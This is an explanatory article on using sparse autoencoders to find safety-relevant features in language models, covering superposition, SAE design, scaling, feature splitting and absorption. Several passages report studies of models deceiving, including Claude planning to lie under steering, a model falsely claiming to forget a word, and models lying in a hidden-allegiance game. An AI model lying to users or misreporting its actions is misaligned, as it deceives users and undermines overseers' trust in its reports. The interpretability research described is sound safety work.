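# Finding safety-relevant features in large language models with sparse autoencoders

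## What a sparse autoencoder extracts, and what makes a feature relevant

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts, called features, that a person can name. Some features seem to match things that developers worry about. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet and found features that respond to backdoors in code, flattery, biological weapons and deception. The SAEs had up to 34 million features each, too many for anyone to look through.

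### Activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the token has a vector, or list of numbers, that holds what the model has computed about it so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output to it, so the stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) most often takes as input the stream's values at a given layer and token, which are called activations.

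There is no reason to expect each coordinate of the residual stream to represent a single concept, such as French or anger. Rotating the whole space, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, would give a model with different coordinates and exactly the same behaviour. The neurons inside a layer are more promising, because each one applies its own nonlinear function and is therefore arguably a natural unit. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and neurons that respond to a single clean concept seem to be rare in large language models.

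### Superposition

A likely reason is that the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the hypothesis that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and that the concept is stronger the further the activation vector extends in that direction. When several concepts are present at once, their vectors add. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network whose concept directions overlap slightly can therefore represent many more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

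Two dimensions can represent three concepts without error when only one is present at a time. For example, three arrows of length 1 can be drawn from the origin of a plane, at 120 degrees to each other, with each arrow representing one concept. The dot product of the activation vector with a concept's arrow gives a reading of how strongly that concept is present. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative readings are interference. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, turns the readings into the correct values of 1, 0 and 0.

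The scheme fails when concepts occur on the same token. If the first two are both present at strength 1, the readings after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the right concepts register at half their strength. If the first stays at 1 but the second is only 0.4, the second's reading is −0.1 and the ReLU sets it to zero. If all three are present at equal strength, they cancel out. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that each concept is absent most of the time. If each of the three appears independently on one token in a hundred, two or more appear together on only about three tokens in ten thousand.

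Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. Given five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data kept the two most important features and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon overlap positively, so a ReLU alone no longer removes the interference between features, and the network learned a small negative offset that pushes this interference below zero. A network without the ReLU never gains by storing more than two features.

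These results show that superposition happens in some trained networks, but not that it happens in Claude or GPT-4. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to such models. Two years later, Templeton and colleagues still described superposition as a useful but little-tested theory, and thought it plausible that some concepts occupy curved, many-dimensional shapes rather than single directions.

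### Encoder, decoder and loss

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a very large set, the natural thing is to try to recover the set. An SAE does so with two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector into a long list of mostly zero values, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from that list. Each entry in the list belongs to one learned unit, a *latent*. For latent number i,

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

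and the rebuilt vector is

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the model's activation vector at one token. The vector eᵢ is the pattern that latent i looks for, and bᵢ is a number that shifts how good the match must be before the latent fires. The result, fᵢ(x), is the latent's activation. The vector dᵢ is its decoder direction, which the latent adds to the rebuilt vector in proportion to its activation, and c is a constant vector that is the same for every token. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small, on average over a great many tokens:

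loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, to which every active latent adds, and λ sets its weight. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could reduce the penalty almost to zero without changing the reconstructed vector, by shrinking all the activations and lengthening all the decoder directions to match.

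A penalty on activity can help uncover concepts because it favours the directions that generated the data, as the earlier example of three arrows in the plane shows. An SAE with three latents pointing along the arrows reconstructs each concept exactly, with a penalty of 1 (taking λ as 1). An SAE with four latents pointing left, right, up and down can also reconstruct every point in the plane, but each of the two slanted arrows requires two active latents, with activations of 0.5 and about 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37. Both reconstructions are perfect, so only the penalty favours the first SAE. In a real model, researchers don't have the generating directions to compare against, so they use low loss as a proxy for what they want. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge this, and they had no principled way to decide how much accuracy to give up for how much sparsity.

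An SAE's latents together form its *dictionary*, and the number of latents is its *width*. *L0* is the average number of latents active on one token. In the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, L0 was below 300, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

Designs differ mainly in how they determine which latents are active. A ReLU latent is active whenever its input is above zero. The penalty holds most latents at zero, but it also shrinks the remaining activations. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) trained this type on GPT-4. Each JumpReLU latent has its own learned threshold, and it passes its input unchanged above the threshold and outputs zero below it. The penalty then counts the active latents,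 regardless of how strongly they activate.

### Latents and features

The literature uses "feature" to mean either a unit or direction inside the network or a property of the input, such as being about the Golden Gate Bridge. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates the two with a distinction from the philosophy of mind, in which the internal signal is the vehicle of a representation and what it stands for is the content. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, calls the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the conceptual features that the language model supposedly represents.

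Here, a *feature* is a concept the model is thought to represent, and a *latent* is something the SAE has learned, which may or may not capture a feature. The definition of a feature is still loose. Elhage and colleagues considered "any function of the input", which is too broad, and "anything a human can understand", which excludes concepts that a model might discover before people do. They tentatively settled on a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. Many papers, including *Scaling Monosemanticity*, call the latents themselves features. In such a paper, a "deception feature" is a latent that activates most strongly on examples about deception, and further evidence is needed to show that the model uses it to represent deception.

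### What "relevant" can mean

Templeton and colleagues call a latent safety-relevant if it has a plausible connection to a way AI systems cause harm. At least three connections would qualify. The latent may fire when a topic related to the harm is present. Turning it up or down may change the model's output. Or fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) may have changed how the latent behaves. People easily confuse these connections, which causes serious problems when the harm in question is lying.

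On the usual philosophical account, which Williams and colleagues summarise, lying means asserting to someone something you do not believe. Novelists, actors and people who are mistaken all say false things without lying, and a text about lies need not contain any. Claude 3 Sonnet has a latent for biding one's time and hiding one's strength, and one of the passages that activate it most is about a man who keeps quiet for nearly ten years before he takes revenge. A model needs something like this latent to summarise a spy novel or a fraud trial, and it can do so honestly. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. These are easy to confuse when interpreting their SAEs, because the SAEs' training text contained none of the user-and-assistant dialogue that Claude handles in use.

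Effects on behaviour are better evidence, though limited. Forcing a latent for secrecy to five times its highest observed value made Claude plan, in its private working notes, to lie to the user. This shows that the direction can produce deceit, but not whether it does so at the levels it reaches in ordinary use. In a second case, the model was asked to forget a word and, without any intervention, falsely claimed to have done so, which a transformer cannot do. One of the latents active just before the answer was for internal conflicts and dilemmas, and forcing it to twice its maximum made the model reveal the word and explain that it cannot forget. The texts that activate this latent are about people facing dilemmas, so someone looking for latents about lying could easily have overlooked it.

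Conversely, a model can say false things while the latents labelled for deception stay inactive. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 models in a game of hidden allegiances, at the moment when the other players demand to know which side the model is on and the truth would probably lose it the game. Every model lied at least once. In Google's SAEs, latents with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" did not activate during most of the lies, while one labelled for secrecy activated reliably. In Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, turning the deception-labelled latents fully down did not stop the lying, although doing the same to banana-related latents did stop the model from talking about bananas. The work is preliminary, with as few as two trials for some models, and bluffing in a game that calls for it is arguably role play. The deception latents may have stayed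 inactive because their labels were wrong, or because nothing in the model represented the bluff as deceit.

One way around this difficulty is to define deception by conduct. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for models that carry out tasks with software tools, counts a statement to the user as deceptive if the record of the model's actions shows that it is misleading on a material point, regardless of intent. For example, a model might report importing ten files when the record shows eight. This gives researchers a clear criterion to test latents against. But Williams and colleagues object that hoping to detect deception from a model's internals assumes a richer definition, in which whether the model is lying depends partly on its internal states.

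A latent can also be relevant because training changed it. Suppose a shop fine-tunes a chatbot on sales conversations, and the chatbot starts to overstate its discounts. Its latents for dishonesty probably date from its original training, which included many stories of betrayal, and fine-tuning may not have changed them. It might instead have changed a latent for hesitant customers, which now leads the chatbot to make inflated claims. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning could find that latent, whereas a search for latents about dishonesty would miss it. The comparison would also find latents for cheerful tone and short paragraphs, since fine-tuning alters those too. Templeton and colleagues left open whether latents can show that fine-tuning has made bad behaviour more likely.

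### Missing features and unmarked latents

Even after an investigator has decided which connection matters, the dictionary may not contain the relevant feature. Training reduces the average reconstruction error over a large body of text, and a concept that rarely appears contributes little to that average. A small error doesn't guarantee that the important features are included either. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with any reconstruction error may fail to capture the features most relevant to behaviour. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that even their largest dictionary was orders of magnitude short of all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. An investigator therefore cannot conclude that the model is being honest just because no deception latent fires.

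The other problem is that training does not identify which latents matter for safety. The loss measures how accurately and how sparsely the SAE reconstructs activations, but not danger or what the model goes on to write. It treats a latent for closing brackets the same way as a latent for backdoors, and a latent's index number is unrelated to its meaning. The link to a safety concern has to come from outside the SAE: from a description of what makes the latent fire, a choice of prompts, a measurement of the latent's effect, or a comparison with a second version of the model.

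## How the number of latents grows

The more latents there are, the more an investigator has to search. Wider dictionaries reconstruct activations more accurately and contain rarer concepts, so researchers have reasons to keep widening them. Researchers also now train a separate dictionary for every layer of a model, and often several per layer.

### Dead latents

In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each trained dictionaries with millions of latents. Templeton and colleagues trained three on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. They counted a latent as dead if it never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the smallest dictionary was dead, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest. The largest had eight times as many latents as the middle one but only about four times as many live ones, roughly 12 million.

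Latents die because an inactive latent adds nothing to the rebuilt vector, so small changes to its weights don't affect the loss and training has no signal for adjusting them. A latent that stops firing on all of the training text usually never fires again, though it still takes up memory and computation. The test may also count some rare latents as dead. A latent that fires on average once in 12 million tokens has a more than 40% chance of not firing in 10 million.

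Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no countermeasures. Two changes cut the share to 7% in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. The first was to start training with each latent's encoder vector eᵢ pointing the same way as its decoder direction dᵢ, so that each latent responds from the outset to activations that its own direction can help to rebuild. The second was an extra term in the loss, which measures how well the most responsive dead latents could together rebuild the error left by the active latents, x − x̂. This gives the dead latents a training signal again and moves them towards whatever the rest of the dictionary misses. OpenAI's dictionary ended up with about 15 million live latents, more than Anthropic's, which was twice as wide.

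Dead latents are now a minor problem, at least at moderate widths. The Qwen team at Alibaba released *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public collection of SAEs with up to 128,000 latents each. They trained it with OpenAI's extra loss term and reported that hardly any latents died. For *Llama Scope*, a collection of similar widths for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) didn't need the extra term. Instead, they let thousands of latents fire on each token at first and lowered the limit over the first tenth of training.

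### What extra width buys

Gao and colleagues also measured how the reconstruction error falls as a dictionary gets wider. For a dictionary with n latents, of which k are active on each token, they fitted this formula to their GPT-4 results:

L(n, k) = exp(α + βₖ ln k + βₙ ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

The constants are α = −0.50, βₖ = 0.26, βₙ = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. L is the squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than that guess. The first term shrinks as n grows, but the second does not depend on n, so adding latents cannot reduce L below the second term.

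With 32 active latents the formula reduces to about

L = 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.20

which gives an error of 0.36 at 1 million latents, 0.30 at 16 million and 0.25 at a billion. Halving the part above the floor takes about 70 times as many latents. The figure for a billion is an extrapolation, since OpenAI's widest dictionary had 16 million.

Letting more latents fire reduces the error with less compute than adding latents. With 128 active, the formula gives an error of 0.28 for 1 million latents, which is lower than the error for 16 million latents with 32 active. But the investigator has four times as many latents to interpret on every token, and reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions in the residual stream.

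Gao and colleagues did not expect the error to have a floor. They suggest that activations may contain some unstructured noise, which sparse directions capture very badly. The floor applies to the dictionaries they trained and is not a proven limit. They point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent could reconstruct every activation exactly if it had a latent for every possible direction and length, but it would reveal nothing about the model. A fall in error is therefore weak evidence that the new latents match new concepts.

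Tests of the latents themselves give better evidence. Gao and colleagues took 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or the language of a text, and measured how well the best single latent predicted the answer. In GPT-2 small, wider dictionaries generally did better. They also replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-latent dictionary, which made GPT-4's predictions only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of its compute. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on a common alternative measure, which compares the damage from using the reconstructions with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Even a poor dictionary scores well on that measure, because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage.

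Wider dictionaries also need more training text. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed before the loss settled grew roughly as n^0.65, so a dictionary 16 times as wide needed about six times as many tokens. Training compute is proportional to width times tokens, so it would rise about a hundredfold. Gao and colleagues expect this relation to break down eventually, because the number of tokens per latent would otherwise shrink towards zero. If every latent needs a fixed number of examples, as Templeton and colleagues suppose in a rough estimate, tokens must grow in proportion to width, and compute in proportion to the square of width.

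Within the GPT-4 family, with 32 active latents, autoencoders trained on larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as width increased. Each new generation of larger models will probably need wider dictionaries than the last.

### The frequency threshold

An investigator cares less about average error than about whether a particular concept has a latent. Templeton and colleagues tested this with concepts Claude 3 Sonnet knows. They gave the model a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on its last token. Claude described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any of the descriptions specifically described the concept. Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but only about 60% of the boroughs had a latent in the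 largest dictionary.

Whether a concept has a latent depends closely on how often the concept appears in text. Templeton and colleagues checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 examples of each. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one over the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, which had 12 million live latents, this was a little rarer than once in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents.

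They measured frequency by searching for each name with a space on either side, so the count for the metal lead includes the verb. More importantly, every test concept had a one-word name. Instances of flattery or plans to deceive are much harder to count in a text, and the threshold may work differently for such concepts.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) uses a simple model to explain why such a threshold should exist. It first assumes that each feature is either present or absent and never needs more than one latent. On a token where the feature is present, the loss is 1 if the dictionary has no latent for it, and λ, the penalty for one active latent, if it does. A latent for a feature that appears on a fraction p of tokens therefore lowers the average loss by p(1 − λ). To get the lowest loss from N latents,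 training should give one to each of the N most common features.

Suppose one token in a hundred is a closing bracket, and one in a hundred million is the name of a particular nerve agent. A latent for closing brackets then lowers the loss a million times as much as a latent for the nerve agent.

Many safety-relevant concepts are rare in this sense. Ordinary web text rarely contains instructions for making a virus more contagious, or an AI system's reasoning about whether someone is testing it. The secret phrase that activates a backdoor may not appear in the SAE's training text at all. General latents for biology or computer security are easy to find in a wide dictionary because people often write about these subjects, but the specific concept an investigator wants may be too rare to get its own latent.

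Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether the threshold depends more on the SAE's training text or on Sonnet's, because the two were very similar. If the SAE's text matters most, training an SAE on narrower data could help. An SAE can also represent a concept through a combination of latents when no single latent stands for it. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But an investigator would have to guess which combination to look for.

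### Counting latents across layers

Anthropic's 34 million latents came from a single layer. Several public collections have fewer latents per SAE but cover every layer, sometimes at more than one site. A site is where in the layer the SAE reads activations, such as the output of the attention sublayer (which moves information between tokens), the output of the MLP sublayer (which processes each token separately) or the residual stream after both.

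Google's Gemma Scope 2 covers all three sites. The 27-billion-parameter model has 62 layers, and McDougall and colleagues trained a dictionary of 262,144 latents at each site in every layer, for a total of 62 × 3 × 262,144, or about 48.8 million latents. Looking at one latent per second without a break would take about a year and a half. Google also trained each dictionary at two levels of sparsity, and for both the original and chat versions of the model, so there are four such sets.

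The table gives the same count for some other open collections, using the widest dictionaries available at every layer and one level of sparsity.

| Model | Layers | Sites per layer | Latents per dictionary | Total latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 3 | 131,072 | 12.6 million |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 3 | 262,144 | 48.8 million |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 1 | 81,920 | 5.2 million |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 40 | 1 | 131,072 | 5.2 million |

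The last of these is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its parameters on each token. The number of latents depends at least as much on what the developers chose to train as on how much knowledge the model contains. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5-27B are about the same size, but one has nine times as many latents as the other.

If a behaviour depends on a combination of latents, the search becomes far larger. For example, a model might lie only when a latent for secrecy in one layer and a latent for the user's questions in another are both active. The 48.8 million latents for Gemma form about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ pairs. A computer that tested a million pairs per second would take about 38 years to test them all, and there are more than ten million times as many triples. Starting from particular prompts makes the search much smaller. If 100 latents are active in each of the 186 dictionaries,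 one token has 18,600 active latents, which form about 173 million pairs.

These totals overstate the number of distinct concepts. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a concept present at layer 30 is often still present at layer 31, and both dictionaries may have a latent for it. When McDougall and colleagues joined single-layer dictionaries to initialize multi-layer ones, they found latents from different layers for nearly the same concept, so each time they chose a latent, they excluded its closest matches in later layers.

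Training one dictionary across all layers would avoid many of these duplicates, but its latents need a separate decoder direction for each layer they help reconstruct. The number of parameters then grows with the square of the number of layers. Google trained such dictionaries only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Its multi-layer dictionaries for the larger models cover just four layers.

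Public SAEs for very large models are scarcer. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, introduced public SAEs for a model with 70 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* introduced the first public SAEs for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37* contains two SAEs for R1, one for general reasoning and one for mathematics. Few independent researchers can run a model of that size, so the release also includes databases of the text that most strongly activates each latent.

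Collecting the training data is itself a major job at this scale. For a first look at another very large model, Kimi K2 Thinking, Goodfire recorded one layer's activations on 3 billion tokens, which took up about 33 terabytes after compression. Each additional layer would need roughly the same amount of storage. Recording at 100 tokens per second would have taken about a year, so Goodfire used software built for serving models to many users at once.

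Wider dictionaries are not always better, even when there is enough compute to train them. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the chat versions of some smaller Qwen3 models. They replaced the attention outputs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the SAEs' reconstructions and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. They found that, at the same L0, dictionaries with about 65,000 latents gave less stable results than those with 16,000. They suggest that the extra latents split stable features into finer, less consistent pieces.

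### Curved features

Added latents may also fail to bring in new concepts because some features may be curved, while the model of one latent per feature assumes that each feature is a single direction. For example, a network might well arrange the hours of the day in a circle, since 11 p.m. is as close to 1 a.m. as it is to 9 p.m.

Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling until there were dozens of latents, each covering a short arc. This is partly due to the sparsity penalty, which is higher for a point between two latents' directions because reconstructing it takes both latents. On a circle of radius 1, with ideal activations and λ set to 1, the penalty averages 1.27 with four evenly spaced latents, 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with 24.

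Each added latent soon reduces the loss only slightly, but for a common feature it does so on many tokens. If the circle is active on one token in a hundred and λ is 0.1, going from eight latents to 24 lowers the average loss by about three millionths per added latent. A latent for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would lower it by less than one billionth. An SAE trained to minimise the loss should therefore split the circle among more latents long before it learns the rare concept.

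Michaud and colleagues modelled how the number of features a dictionary finds grows with its width, N. In their model, the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+a), and the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−b. If b is larger than a, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If b is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+b)/(1+a)), and the share of latents that correspond to a new feature falls towards zero. They also simulated a case in which only the most common feature was curved. With b much smaller than a, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents all went to the curved one.

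A scaling law cannot show which of these is happening in a real model, because the loss falls as a power of N in both cases. The frequency threshold doesn't show this either, because when b is smaller than a, the formulas give the rarest feature found a frequency proportional to N^−(1+b), which is hard to distinguish from 1/N when b is small.

Some evidence suggests that real SAEs avoid the problem. When the training points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss levelled off early and the SAEs did not divide up the shape. Real features may well vary in strength in the same way. Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of crowding in SAEs trained on language and vision models. If many latents share one curved feature, their decoder directions should be nearly parallel. The SAEs differed somewhat in how close each latent was to its nearest neighbour, but this did not settle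 whether latents were crowding onto the same feature.

### Finding all the features

Templeton and colleagues judged that finding all the features in every layer of a language model would take much more compute than training the model. They called this untenable, which weakens the hope that a wide enough SAE dictionary would list everything a model represents, including whatever is dangerous. They said the field needed far more efficient algorithms, and suggested dictionaries that run only a few of their parts on each token and training methods that can learn a rare feature from fewer examples.

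They published no calculation behind this estimate, but the sizes of current dictionaries make it believable. Every latent has an encoder vector and a decoder direction, each with as many numbers as the residual stream has dimensions (5,120 in Qwen3.5-27B). At one level of sparsity, *Qwen-Scope* has about 54 billion parameters for this model, twice as many as the model itself. A dictionary with a billion latents for a single layer would have about 10 trillion parameters. Even then, nobody could confirm that it contained every feature. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features there are or how to tell when they had found them all, and they wondered whether "all the features" was the right way to think about the problem.

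Developers of open collections have mostly used their compute to cover more layers and models. The widest dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 have about 1 million latents and are available at only four layers of each model. McDougall and colleagues say they are now more excited about tasks such as debugging strange behaviour than about basic research into new SAE designs. Most people outside the large companies therefore work with dictionaries much narrower than Anthropic's 2024 dictionaries. If Anthropic's threshold holds for other models, a dictionary of 262,144 latents will probably have no latent for a concept much rarer than one token in 260,000. For the 81,920 latents at each layer of Qwen3.5-27B, the limit would be about one token in 80,000.

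## Why one concept rarely matches one latent

A wider dictionary has more latents, and they also differ from those in a narrower one. Templeton and colleagues compared their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and found that a single San Francisco latent in the narrowest became two latents in the middle one and eleven more specific latents in the widest. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. The resulting latents have related meanings and point in similar directions. The two wider dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents with no apparent counterpart in the narrowest.

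Splitting is manageable if the investigator can find all the pieces. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied the first letter of a word, a concept for which the right answer is always known. In one of Google's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, "starts with L" had split into one latent for lowercase words and one for capitalised words. Chanin and colleagues trained classifiers on the best latent, then the best two, and so on, and scored each by F1, which is 1 if the classifier catches every case without a false alarm. The second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01, which suggests that the concept had two pieces.

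### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to notice. A general latent seems to track a concept, but it fails to activate on some instances of that concept because a more specific latent activates instead.

Suppose a model represents deception with a unit vector u and financial fraud with an orthogonal unit vector v, and that financial fraud always involves deception. On a token about cheating at cards, the activation vector is u, and on a token about fraud it is u + v. The obvious dictionary has one latent that detects u and adds it to the reconstruction, and another that does the same for v. Both fire on a fraud token, so the sparsity penalty is 2 (taking λ as 1).

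Training can lower the penalty by making the deception latent detect u − v and the fraud latent add u + v. On the card-cheating token, the deception latent's activation is (u − v) · u = 1 and the fraud latent's is 0, so the rebuilt vector is still u. On the fraud token, the deception latent's activation is (u − v) · (u + v) = 1 − 1 = 0, so only the fraud latent fires, adding u + v. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty on the fraud token has fallen to 1.41, the length of u + v.

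If 1,000 tokens in a large sample involve deception and 200 of those involve fraud, the result is:

| | Tokens | Deception latent fires, without absorption | Deception latent fires, with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial fraud | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Other deception | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Total penalty | | 1,200 | 1,083 |

The deception latent now misses every case of fraud. It still fires only on deception, so reading the texts that activate it most strongly would not reveal the problem. If the dictionary also had absorbing latents for phishing, perjury and romance scams, with 200 tokens each, the deception latent would catch only 200 of the 1,000 tokens. Setting the deception latent to zero would not remove deception from the fraud tokens, because the fraud latent supplies u there.

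Chanin and colleagues proved a more general version, in which the deception latent's encoder direction is u − δv and the fraud latent's decoder direction is v + δu, where δ ranges from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). Reconstruction is perfect for every δ. Their penalty, which omits the factor for the length of the decoder direction, is p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀, where p₁₁ is the share of tokens with both features and p₁₀ the share with only the general one. The penalty therefore falls steadily as δ rises, as long as the specific feature ever occurs.

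In an experiment with four artificial features, an SAE with four latents recovered all four when they appeared independently. When one feature (the specific one) appeared only alongside another (the general one), the specific feature's latent absorbed the general feature, while the SAE still recovered the two unrelated features. Absorption can also be partial. When the general feature varied in strength, its latent fired at only 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and not at all when the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75. In another test, the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, and the general feature's latent still fell to 0.67 when both were present. TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but they also absorb features, because representing two features with one latent lets another latent be active within the fixed limit.

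The clearest case in a real model comes from a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, which has a latent that detects words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81 but does not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead. Chanin and colleagues compared this latent's decoder direction with that of a linear probe, a classifier trained on the model's activations to recognise words starting with S. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was 0.12. The main S latent's similarity to the probe was about five times as high, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly as much of the S direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for S when asked for the word's first letter. After they removed the S component from the latent's direction, setting the latent to zero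 no longer had a significant effect.

To measure how common absorption is, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which all the main latents for that letter were inactive. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and its direction was at least slightly similar to the probe's. Every SAE they tested showed absorption, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per token. The count is probably too low, since it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the feature together. They also measured absorption only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a later token.

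Changing the sparsity level mostly replaces one error with another. Letter latents tended to miss many words in dictionaries with a low L0, and to catch more words but raise more false alarms in those with a high L0. More training data does not reliably help either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found that dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often had less absorption than matching ones trained on 500 million.

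The words starting with S that a latent misses are easy to count, because we can identify those words without an SAE, but missed cases of an abstract concept are much harder to count. Templeton and colleagues found it hard to measure how reliably a latent fires on text that fits its description, because such text is difficult to generate without bias. To measure this for deception, an investigator would need labelled examples of many kinds of deception, including kinds that nobody had thought to look for.

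### Canonical units

In the fraud example, one feature implies the other, but a wide dictionary can also merge independent features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The wider dictionary is sparser, but it has no latent for blue. Similarly, a dictionary might have latents for deceptive emails, deceptive adverts and deceptive testimony, but none for deception in general.

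Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if the set is unique and complete and its units can't be broken down further. Some researchers had hoped that a wide enough SAE would find such a set. To test completeness, Leask and colleagues added latents from a wider SAE to a narrower one, one at a time, which they call stitching. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent carries information that the narrower SAE lacked. If the error rises, the latent duplicates something already there and can only be swapped in for the latents it overlaps with.

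They did this with eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, from 768 to 98,304 latents wide, and two for Gemma 2 2B. The wider dictionaries contained both new latents and finer versions of old ones. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted latents by their cosine similarity to the nearest latent in the narrower dictionary. Latents below 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma tended to be new. The researchers chose these cut-offs by inspecting the data, so the boundary between the two kinds is partly a matter of judgement. Some latents in the wider dictionaries were close to several latents in the narrower one, as a "blue square" latent would be to separate "blue" and "square" latents.

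Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first to see whether its latents break down further. It split a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Many of the parts resembled latents from a narrower dictionary. Widening a dictionary therefore fills gaps but also merges concepts that a narrower one keeps apart, and perhaps no width avoids both problems. The researchers are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they advise trying several widths and keeping whichever suits the task.

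### Different seeds, different latents

Even SAEs of the same width can learn different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which determines the initial weights. Because latents come in no particular order, Paulo and Belrose used a standard algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other, making the average cosine similarity as high as possible. They did this once with encoder vectors and once with decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

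Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia 160M, a very small model, using different random seeds. The two shared only 42% of their latents. Two dictionaries of 131,072 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained seven more dictionaries for Pythia, an average of about 35% of the latents in one dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the curve that fitted it best levelled off above zero.

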